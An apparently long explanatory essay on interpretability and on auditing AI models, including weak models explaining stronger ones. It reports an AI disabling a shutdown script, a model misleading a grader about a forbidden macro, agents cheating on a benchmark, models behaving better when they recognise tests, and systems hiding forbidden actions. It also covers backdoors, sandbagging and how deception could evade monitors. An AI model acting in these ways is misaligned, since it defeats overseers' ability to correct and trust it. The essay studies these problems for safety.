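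Shone and Dunlap found that in models researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, finetuning reuses functions neurons already had from pretraining. A model could therefore become dangerous while its neurons' old labels stayed roughly correct. An unusual prompt could also activate one of the accidental connections that Turner and colleagues describe, and no sample would reveal the effect.

Labeling every neuron individually is therefore not enough for safety. An auditor could also label combinations of neurons, but this would make the task enormously larger.

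### The case for understanding everything

People who still want full understanding often cite the risk of deception. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares studying a deceptive model's behaviour to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. The answer may be informative, but it isn't reliable. Amodei thinks people disagree so much about the risk partly because nobody can catch a model in the middle of a deceitful thought, which leaves them with theoretical arguments that some find compelling and others laughable. He adds that developers currently discover jailbreaks one at a time, but might be able to block all of them systematically if they could see inside the model.

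Amodei wants an "MRI for AI" and in 2025 bet strongly that researchers would have one within five to ten years. Anthropic had by then found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3 percent of the concepts in Sonnet.

But his goals don't require completeness. He wants a scan that is likely to find a wide range of problems, and his target for 2027 is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems". He also says that interpretability is not all-or-nothing. The medical comparison fits this more modest aim, since a hospital scan is useful even though it doesn't describe every cell.

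In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the stricter goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao's first reason is that when a model's behaviour fits several hypotheses, knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to tell which is right. For example, a model might behave well in every test because it has learned to be honest or because it recognises tests. The mechanisms would differ even if the answers were the same. Gao also thinks the field has made plenty of progress toward simpler and more faithful circuits, including through work on models in which most connections are absent.

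This is a good argument for studying mechanisms, but it doesn't show that researchers need to understand all of them. To tell whether a model behaves well because it is honest or because it recognises the tests, they need to understand whatever drives its behaviour in those tests.

One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asks what full understanding would mean. If it means a person can answer any question about the model without delegating to another system, the commenter thinks it is unattainable, because reality is very detailed, AI systems inherit much of that detail, and no human can hold it all in mind. A weaker definition would give the person a long time to answer each question. That is closer to what an auditor does, but the auditor still has to think of the right questions.

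### The case for settling for less

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a similar objection in May 2025, in an article that called the quest for mechanistic interpretability misguided. They argued that models are complex systems, and that nobody should expect to compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. This is convincing if one person has to understand the whole model, but less so if other models can search a database of labels, since nobody has to compress the database. The difficulty with such a database is explaining what combinations of neurons do.

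Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. In May 2025 Nanda published a post arguing that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that researchers have no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give robust guarantees. But according to the summary of a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, identifying 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should still help, provided other techniques fill the gaps.

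Whether that is enough depends on which concepts the tools miss. If they miss concepts at random, they will probably detect a plan with many steps at one of those steps. If they miss the same tenth of the concepts every time, a plan built from those concepts could stay hidden however many steps it took.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that the DeepMind team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. The team now picks problems that matter for safety and measures progress on "proxy tasks", tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to 0 percent, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted one steering vector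 for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. This revealed a serious flaw in the safety evaluation, even though the researchers didn't understand most of the model.

Nanda and colleagues also regret how they studied sparse autoencoders in 2024. They tried to reduce reconstruction error without knowing how small an error would be useful. They learned more by testing predictions, such as that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data. That prediction was mostly false. The autoencoders were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, but researchers who already knew what they wanted to study did better by building a dataset for it.

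In some cases, the team didn't need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The team read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown did, it always complied.

Nanda and colleagues concede in the post that ambitious methods might succeed with more time, and that undirected basic science might produce the largest breakthroughs. One reader asked what would have happened if Newton or Darwin had worked only on ideas whose uses they could foresee within ten years. The team replied that some of the field should do undirected research, but that researchers' tastes already draw too many people to it.

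The Gemini case also depends on the model writing down the reasoning that matters. A year later, this had become a less safe assumption.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team also shifted its priorities, according to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). Its main focus had been a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved substantially toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward describing models at other levels of abstraction.

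One reason Lindsey gives is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to investigate why. These investigations often depend on what the model was representing when it acted, which its output may not reveal. Another reason is that Anthropic wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

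The team also worries that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems in future. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

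These reasons concern urgency and don't show that full decomposition is impossible. The announcement came only ten days after Shone and Dunlap reported that neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed. If anything, looking inside models is more valuable when their reasoning is less readable. But a team that has to explain last month's incident can't wait for a description of every neuron.

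### Neurons as detectors and controls

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap test whether neurons are useful for this kind of work. Neurons need no further training, unlike most tools for detecting or controlling behaviour. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to recognise something in a model's activations. Shone and Dunlap search for suitable neurons with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, using the passages that activate each neuron most, its automated description, and the tokens that its output vector promotes.

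In Shone and Dunlap's tests, the chosen neurons mostly beat keyword and similarity searches at detecting harmful text, but classifiers trained on labelled examples tended to do better still. A classifier is therefore the better choice for a developer who has good examples. Neurons are more useful for a new kind of harm, when nobody has collected examples yet.

The neurons' output vectors also steered models about as well as trained methods did. To increase or reduce a behaviour, a researcher can add or subtract the output vector of a neuron that already promotes it.

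Shone and Dunlap audited models that other researchers had given known problems. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave much more widely. Others showed subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour from the weights. This partly addresses the problem of rare triggers, because the weights change whether or not anyone knows the trigger.

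The auditors also examined "unlearning" methods, which developers use to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resemble backdoors. A model could therefore pass a test of its answers while the facts were still in its weights. The auditors didn't need a description of every neuron to discover this. But to certify that a better method had removed the facts, they would have to rule out every other place where the model might store them.

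### Turning activations into sentences

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate a whole activation vector into a few short paragraphs, without dividing it into units. The vector is the residual stream at one layer on one token, so it combines the output of every earlier neuron and attention head at that position.

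A natural language autoencoder has two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- **The activation verbalizer** receives the vector in place of one token in its prompt and writes an explanation of it.
- **The activation reconstructor** reads only the explanation and tries to recover the vector. It has the same layers as the original model up to the one that produced the vector, followed by a simple learned transformation.

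Training minimises the average squared distance between the original vector h and the reconstruction:

loss = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

Here z is the verbalizer's explanation and AR(z) is the vector that the reconstructor produces from it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer can't, because it outputs separate words, so it learns by reinforcement learning instead. It writes several explanations of each vector, and training favours those that lead to better reconstructions.

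The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained, as OpenAI did, but they calculate it for whole vectors instead of single neurons. If always guessing the average vector gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives an error of 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their explanations left out 20% to 40% of the variance.

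The loss does not require the explanation to make sense to a person, so the two modules could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both modules on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 described what a model reading a passage might be attending to. Without this step, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers also paraphrased the finished explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

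The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before anything in the prompt plausibly hinted at it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

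In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it hadn't. Its written output contained no reasoning about this, but the explanations described the variable as a way to mislead whoever graded the task.

### How much the explanations reveal in an audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if the explanation of any of those tokens referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they flagged 16 percent of responses in a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never mentioned being tested. They flagged 26 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1 percent in ordinary conversations.

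Nobody can check these figures directly, because there is no independent record of what the model had recognised, so the researchers changed things that should affect them. Rewriting test prompts to seem more realistic generally lowered the rate, and steering the model toward or away from test awareness moved it in the expected direction. This is good evidence that the measure responds to test awareness, but the percentages mean little, since checking 500 tokens would have flagged more responses than checking 50. In a blackmail test, the model expressed test awareness in more responses than the method flagged, apparently because the sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

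The most direct test of auditing used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because the documents claimed that reward models gave such recipes higher scores. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model was using what it had learned about reward models to exploit their biases.

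Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder won between 12 and 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for agents without one, even when those agents had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the motive behind them. When agents could search the pretraining documents, they often found the invented study almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder gave no benefit.

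The success rate is a large improvement and still far too low to support a claim that a model has no hidden motive. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a motive like this one, and that an audit finds such a motive 15 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability is

(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) = 0.086

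or 8.6 percent, barely lower than before. Twenty audits would all miss the motive only about 4 percent of the time if their failures were independent. They probably aren't. An autoencoder trained on a later layer of the same model often mentioned its individual biases but never the concept of reward-model bias, and repeating the audit at that layer might never have revealed it.

The explanations also contain made-up claims. One explanation, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anyone can check a claim about the text by reading it, but checking claims about the model's reasoning requires separate evidence. The researchers therefore use the method mainly to form hypotheses, which they test in other ways.

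The verbalizer also takes a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining one layer of a 10,000-token transcript takes 5 million tokens. And it may be unable to put some information into words. The researchers give the example of a backdoor trigger that a model can't describe, even though other methods can detect it. Descriptions of individual neurons might be more useful there.

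### Which claims need every neuron

An auditor can establish that something is in a model by finding it once. One such finding was enough to show that "unlearned" facts were still in a model, and another that faulty training data had caused answers in the wrong language. The auditor needs good evidence for the finding but doesn't need to explain the rest of the model.

Comparisons don't require completeness either. A developer can check whether a new set of tests is more realistic than the old one by measuring test awareness on both. Even if the method misses half the cases, the comparison is informative as long as it misses about the same share in both sets.

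Developers can estimate how often a model misbehaves on ordinary tasks by running it on many of them, without explaining any neurons. The estimate is misleading if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, as Sonnet 4.5 did. Interpreting part of the model can help show how much of its good behaviour depends on that recognition.

Claims of absence, such as "this model has no hidden trigger" or "no prompt can get past its refusals", are much harder to support because they cover every mechanism in the model and every possible input. An auditor who wants to establish them by inspecting the model needs a complete explanation. Labels for all the neurons would be only part of that explanation, which would also have to cover the attention heads and the important combinations, and hold on text that nobody has tested.

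A developer could make such a claim easier to support by changing the model. For instance, the developer could fix every unexplained neuron at its average activation and release that version if it still worked nearly as well. Every neuron still active would then have a description. Any neuron with a confident but wrong description would also remain active, so the claim would depend on how well someone had checked the descriptions.

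## The argument for using a weaker model to explain a stronger one

OpenAI's explainer, GPT-4, was far more capable than its subject, GPT-2 XL. An auditor checking whether the world's most capable model is trustworthy can't use a stronger explainer, because none exists. A second copy of the model could explain it, but if the model is deceptive, the copy might well help hide the deception.

In the passage that The Decoder quotes, OpenAI's team wrote that if smaller, trustworthy explainers couldn't manage a full audit, researchers might at least learn enough from them to design better ones. But when OpenAI announced the work, it stressed instead that explanations would improve as AI models became more capable. For the strongest model, this conflicts with the hope of relying on smaller explainers, because the explainers that improve most are also the ones that most need an audit.

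### What Leike wanted from the explanations

Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper, co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2023. The team had four years and a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people. Leike told 80,000 Hours that he didn't know how to do this and doubted that anyone did. His plan was to align a system about as capable as the best human alignment researchers, then have it work on aligning its successor, and so on.

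He thought an audit of such a system needed both fine detail, so that it didn't miss anything important, and coverage of the whole network. Human researchers studying small parts of a model got only the detail. Having GPT-4 describe every neuron was a first attempt at both, and he said a version that worked really well would be "a complete game changer".

Leike also distinguished methods that train a model to be aligned from methods that check whether the training worked, and he put interpretability in the second group. After training, researchers would search the model for signs of deception or of plans to copy its own weights out of the company's control. If their tools were good enough to detect such signs and they found none, that would be some evidence of alignment.

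He made limited claims for the approach. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, another interview from 2023, he called interpretability "neither necessary, nor sufficient" for alignment, and he thought neurons were not quite the right unit to explain. He also didn't insist that the explainer be weaker than the model it explains. The case for a weak explainer therefore needs more support than his plan provides. It depends on five claims, some much stronger than others.

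### Weaker models are easier to trust

A model can't carry out a deception beyond its abilities, and Leike argues that lying consistently is difficult. A model that lies only some of the time, or admits to a lie when asked, is an ineffective deceiver. A dangerous model would have to lie consistently under any questioning, and developers can measure how well a model does this before relying on it. People may also have used and studied an older, smaller model for years.

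But a weak model makes more mistakes, and a wrong label misleads an auditor just as badly whether it comes from a mistake or from deception. The weak model may also not be independent of the model it explains. Developers often train small models on the output of large ones, and a small model could have acquired through subliminal learning the disposition that the auditor is looking for.

The auditor can reduce this risk by choosing an explainer that is older than the subject or comes from another developer, and by comparing labels from several explainers. These precautions make it less likely that all the explainers would hide the same thing, though they don't prove that any of them is honest.

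Using a different model also has a disadvantage. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Leike for 80,000 Hours, asked whether GPT-4 might be the best judge of its own neurons. Leike was doubtful, and asked whether Wiblin could look at his own neurons and explain them. But *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model trained to explain itself generally does better than a different model trained to explain it. A weaker explainer lacks the stronger model's privileged access to its own computations, as well as some of its general ability.

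### Describing a neuron is easier than doing the model's job

Leike is optimistic about oversight because he thinks judging a piece of work is generally easier than producing it. Most people would struggle to find every bug in a long program but can confirm a bug once someone points to it. In an experiment he describes, critiques written by a model from the GPT-3.5 generation helped people find 50 percent more flaws in summaries.

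Describing a neuron seems easier still, since its activation is one number per token. A model explaining the recipe neuron has to recognise British recipes but doesn't have to write them. Similarly, no single neuron in a theorem-proving model does the whole proof.

But a neuron in a late layer can use what every earlier layer has computed. One might, for example, fire at the first invalid step of a mathematical proof. Its correct description is short, but an explainer that couldn't follow the proofs would see only that the excerpts shared a subject, and would probably write "steps in mathematical proofs". GPT-4 made a similar mistake with the neuron that responded to an earlier misspelling. How hard a neuron is to describe depends on the finest distinction it draws, and neurons in a very capable model may draw some distinctions that only a very capable model can recognise.

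A weak explainer can partly get around this by making its own test cases. Leike suggests planting a flaw in good work, which is much easier than finding an existing flaw. The explainer could take a hundred correct proofs, change a sign in one line of each, and run the subject model on both versions. If the neuron fires on the altered lines but not on the originals, the explainer has learned what the neuron responds to without having to judge a proof. The explainer still has to suspect that errors matter, and a model that couldn't see the errors in the original excerpts would have no reason to. It could, however, try a standard list of alterations on every neuron.

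### Anyone can check an explanation against the activations

A label predicts numbers that anyone with the model's weights can compute. Leike compares this access to a perfect brain scanner that can record every neuron at every moment and change any of them.

His example is a neuron in GPT-2 that fires on text about Canada. To test that label, a researcher should write new passages about Canada and about similar subjects, and edit Canada out of other passages. The results don't depend on who wrote the label or why. This is the best reason to think an auditor could use an explainer without fully trusting it.

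These tests are much better at exposing false labels than incomplete ones. For example, the recipe neuron might also fire on a rare phrase that triggers harmful behaviour. A dishonest explainer that had noticed the phrase could leave it out of the label and, if it also chose the test passages, out of those too.

Leike has proposed a way to detect this kind of omission in code reviews. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model to distinguish good code from code with a planted flaw, and ask another copy to describe any flaws it finds. If the first copy recognises many flaws that the second never mentions, the model can detect problems it isn't reporting. He calls this difference the discriminator–critique gap.

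The same comparison should work for neurons. Suppose a fine-tuned copy of the explainer correctly predicts whether a neuron fires in 90 percent of passages, while predictions based on the neuron's written label are right in only 70 percent. The explainer can evidently detect something that isn't in the label. It might be withholding this information or be bad at putting it into words, but either way the auditor knows that the label is incomplete. A small gap is weaker evidence that the label is complete, because both copies would miss a rare phrase that neither had seen.

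Training explainers on people's ratings carries a further risk. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Leike for AXRP, worried that a model trained to write good critiques might learn to write ones that only sound good, and that people who relied on it would then get worse at noticing the difference. Leike agreed that this was a serious concern and proposed deliberately training a deceptive model to see how much effort it takes to get it past the checks.

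### The descriptions add up to knowledge of the whole

In at least one case, a weak checker can certify the work of a far stronger reasoner. A proof checker is a simple program that could never discover a difficult proof, but it can confirm one by testing each step against fixed rules, because a proof is valid if every step is valid.

Neuron labels have no such rules. Accurate labels didn't reveal that the invoice-paying agent would split a payment, and nobody has a procedure for deriving a guarantee about the model from a million labels. Leike told 80,000 Hours that even if researchers really understood how a model worked, he didn't know how that would let them solve alignment.

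An auditor can still test a particular set of labels together by using them to predict what the agent will do. For example, the explainer might predict from the labels that suppressing the neurons for approval limits will make the agent stop splitting payments. The auditor then suppresses those neurons and checks whether it stops. Making this prediction may well take more ability than writing any of the labels, because it involves the relations among many neurons at once. A stronger, less trusted model could make the prediction while the weak, trusted model only runs the test, so the trusted model would at least still control the evidence.

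### A weaker model has terms for the stronger model's concepts

OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that a neuron might represent a concept people have no word for. Leike saw no reason in principle why a network should use human concepts, but he expected it to contain many of them, because people developed those concepts for their usefulness. He also pointed out that people already have some of the concepts that matter most for alignment, such as lying.

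That is somewhat reassuring for a search for deception, but less so for a complete explanation. Researchers can test the claim in chess, where computers have long played better than any person. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in its network that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

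AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with worse lines it had considered, and assumed that some concept explained the preference. They represented the concept as a direction v in the network's activation space, and required

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activations along the preferred line and z⁻ its activations along a worse one. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.) Among the directions that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which favours simple directions. To find advanced ideas, they used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, the stronger of them good enough to score about 68 percent against the other.

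They then tested whether a weaker player could learn each concept. The player was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. A second filter, which kept only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, removed 27.1 percent of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

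Four leading grandmasters each tried four puzzles per concept, on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and calculations, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per test for each of the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the players together improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, a substantial gain from so little teaching. But Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group that took both tests without the lesson, and they note that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, so some of the gain could come from practice or easier puzzles.

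In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5, inviting Black to chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreated to e3, where the grandmaster would have put it in the first place. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king weaker, which makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen several moves later. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained why it worked. The player's score on puzzles for this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four. With another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards, and the researchers concluded that this player probably hadn't learned the idea.

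So people can learn some concepts they lacked, which is encouraging for the use of weak explainers. We can't tell from the study how many, because the researchers had already discarded the concepts that a weaker network failed to learn. Nor does the 97.6 percent estimate the share of concepts that can't be taught, because many of the rejected candidates may have applied to only one position or meant nothing.

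The way the grandmasters learned is a bigger problem for neuron labels. The researchers taught them with puzzles because they had no shared language for the new ideas. They summarise the bishop concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, with some tactics mixed in. That description would fit many good moves, so a weak model given only that description could hardly predict when the concept is active. For a neuron that represents a concept like this, a set of examples might explain more than any label. An auditor could test the examples much as the researchers did, by training a weak model on some and checking whether it predicts the neuron's activations on others.

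### Weak teachers are a different idea

Weak-to-strong generalization also pairs a weak model with a strong one, but it trains the strong model on examples labeled by the weak one. If this works, the strong model behaves well, but the method doesn't explain what happens inside it. A weak explainer tries to explain what happens inside the strong model without changing it.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used small models to stand in for people, who will one day have to supervise models much smarter than they are. The researchers hoped that a strong model trained on a small model's labels wouldn't copy the mistakes in them, because a strong model already has much of the relevant knowledge from pretraining. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also has some representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The labels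 then only have to indicate which of the things it knows the task is about.

Leike uses an idealised calculation to show why this might take few examples. If a single neuron recorded whether a piece of code was bad, researchers would need a number of labelled examples proportional to the logarithm of the number of neurons to find it, since each example can rule out about half of the remaining candidates. For the 30.6 million neurons of DeepSeek-V3, that is about 25 examples. The true number would be higher because real models don't store knowledge so neatly and weak teachers make mistakes, but the task would still be very different from describing every neuron.

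Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

The strong ceiling is the score the same strong model gets when trained on correct labels. If the weak teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 15 of a possible 20 points, or 75 percent. A student no better than its teacher recovers nothing. The measure is unstable when the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling is small. If the teacher scores 60 and the ceiling is 62, one point of noise in the student's score changes the result by 50 percentage points.

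OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) reports that GPT-4, trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on 22 language tasks. When the researchers also rewarded GPT-4 for confident answers, even those that contradicted the weaker model, it recovered nearly 80 percent of the gap and performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Results were much worse on data about people's preferences, which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and which is closer to what alignment needs, and no method worked in every setting.

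The researchers also give two reasons the real problem may be harder. Pretraining text contains a lot of human behaviour, so a future model might easily imitate human errors, while GPT-4 had little reason to learn a small model's errors. The text also shows people doing these language tasks well, which may have made GPT-4's ability unusually easy to bring out. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses the method mathematically and finds that the main limits are the quality of the weak model and the training objective. It also warns against training the student for too long on weak labels, because the student starts to fit their errors.

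Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported an attempt to have AI agents improve on these methods. The weak teacher was a Qwen chat model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap on a set of chat tasks. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, about 800 hours in total, and recovered 97 percent at a cost of about $18,000.

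The agents' best method also recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics and 47 percent on coding. The second-best recovered 75 percent on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. The agents had apparently found a method that suited two particular small models, though Anthropic tested only one idea, once.

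Some agents also tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, and had the student choose it without using the teacher. Another was supposed to predict whether pieces of code worked, but ran them instead. Anthropic caught these attempts and disqualified them. Agents that write neuron explanations for a score could also cheat, for instance by developing a private code with the simulator. Whoever runs such a system needs a test that the agents can't alter, and someone to read the explanations.

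An auditor could combine the two ideas by training a strong explainer on a weak explainer's labels. The strong explainer might describe neurons that the weak one couldn't. But the auditor couldn't be sure of trusting it, and would again have to rely on checking its explanations against the activations.

### Chains of explainers

A model at the level of GPT-2 is probably too weak to explain much of a frontier model, but there are models of every size in between. A trusted model could explain a slightly stronger one. If the audit finds nothing wrong, the second model could explain a third, and so on. Leike's plan works the same way. He thinks aligning the next generation of models is much easier than aligning superintelligence, provided that people are confident in each generation before they use it to work on the next. Burns and colleagues also got their best results on chess puzzles by training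 a series of intermediate models, so several small steps can work better than one large one, at least for passing on labels.

Explanations may lose something at every step. Suppose each model has to restate the descriptions for the weaker model below it until they reach one that people understand and trust. If each link keeps 90 percent of what matters, five links keep

0.9⁵ = 0.59

or 59 percent, and ten keep 35 percent. If each link keeps 99 percent, five keep 95 percent. Leike doesn't estimate the loss, and these rates are only illustrations. The calculation also assumes that every link loses a fresh tenth of what it receives. If the same difficult tenth defeats every model, the chain as a whole keeps 90 percent, though that tenth may include the concepts an auditor most needs.

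Independent checks would make a large difference, because an auditor can score the last description directly against the strongest model's activations. If "numbers in British recipes" has become "numbers" along the way, testing the description on a few American recipes will reveal the change, however many models the label passed through. If checks at each link found and repaired half of what was lost, five links would keep 77 percent. The checks couldn't repair a distinction that the weaker model can't express.

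Trust behaves differently from information, because a model that secretly works against its auditors could, once approved, approve successors that do the same. If each audit has a 2 percent chance of approving such a model, the chance of at least one such approval over five independent audits is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent. To guard against this, the auditor could have the original trusted model retest a random sample of labels at every link, so that the fifth audit doesn't depend entirely on whether the fourth model is trustworthy.

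Researchers disagree sharply about whether any plan of this general kind is achievable. In an August 2026 debate (gustaf 2026, *Transcript*), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, expected aligning superhuman systems to be beyond current human institutions and anything close to them. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

### Audits, monitors and the danger of training on explanations

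The simplest use for a weak explainer is to audit a stronger model before release. Leike's test of success was whether interpretability revealed something new about a reward model. Flaws in a reward model can spread to every model trained on its scores. Reward models are also a good first subject because researchers can check a finding by editing an answer and seeing whether its score changes.

Explanations could also help with monitoring. A developer might record the activations of a few hundred well-tested neurons while the model works, and have a small model read their labels and raise an alarm. The monitor has to run all the time, so it should use little compute, which favours a weak reader. But it also has to work on whatever the model is doing, including tasks that nobody had in mind when they tested the labels.

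The most tempting and riskiest use of an explanation is to guide training. For example, if an explanation identifies a neuron that is active when the model lies, the developer could penalise that activity. Leike thinks this would probably make the tool useless. Training reinforces any change that lowers the penalty, so the model could either stop lying or go on lying while representing it with different neurons. In the second case, the labelled neuron would no longer be active when the model lied, and the next audit would find nothing. Leike based this on judgement, without an experiment to support it.

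It is safer to use the explanation to find the cause, as Anthropic's researchers did when they traced Claude's unexpected Russian to faulty training data. Removing bad data does not directly train the model to change its representations, so the explanations should remain useful for checking the result.

Even a developer who never trains on the audit can spoil it by repeating the training until a model passes. Suppose 99 percent of training runs produce a model with a hidden motive, and the audit misses a fifth of these models but never fails a good one. In 1,000 runs, 198 bad models and 10 good ones would pass, so a model that passes has a 95 percent chance of having the motive. The many failed audits before the pass would be much better evidence about the training method than the pass itself.

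### Transluce's plan for an oversight model

In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, published in July 2026, Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce proposes training a model specifically to answer questions about another model. The plan relies far more on checking than on choosing a weak explainer. The trained model would turn each question into a short computer program, predict what would make the program return a positive result, and give people the program to run for themselves.

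One example concerns sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The program generates 20 tasks of a given kind and gives each to the subject model twice, once with a notice that the task is a safety evaluation and once without. A separate model rates the skill of each reply from 0 to 10. If replies without the notice score more than 1.5 points higher on average, the program reports a gap. The oversight model must find the kinds of task that produce this gap.

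Programs could also change the subject's activations or fine-tune it, so the approach covers experiments on neurons as well as on behaviour. The oversight model would first learn from the results of very many such programs, then practise on harder problems with checkable answers, and finally learn to take questions in ordinary language. Steinhardt points out that the data for the first stage can't be wrong, because the answers come from running the programs. His working hypothesis is that programs like these can express any well-defined question about a model.

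A result can be correct without answering the intended question. In the sandbagging example, the notice might make the subject more cautious, and the rating model might give cautious replies lower scores. The program would then report a gap even though the subject was trying just as hard. Other questions on Steinhardt's list, such as whether a model has an objective it wouldn't admit to, are harder to turn into a program, because someone must first decide what observation would count as a yes.

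Searching for positive results also produces false ones. If individual ratings vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of 20 ratings each has a standard error of about 0.63. A difference above 1.5 would arise by chance in about 9 of every 1,000 kinds of task. An oversight model that searched thousands of kinds would find many such false results, so people should retest each finding on new tasks before they believe it.

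Under this plan the oversight model doesn't have to be weak, because people can check a positive finding without trusting the model. A report of no sandbagging is harder to check, since the model could have searched badly or withheld what it found. One test for this, proposed by Leike, is to train a subject model to sandbag on one kind of task and see whether the oversight model detects it.

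## What experiments show about weak and strong explainers

A weak explainer is less capable than its subject and, being a different model, lacks privileged access to the subject's computations. Experiments since 2024 give some idea of how much each disadvantage matters, although most used explainers at least as large as their subjects. OpenAI also used explainers at least as large as the subject, GPT-2, when it found that explanation scores rose slowly with the explainer's capability.

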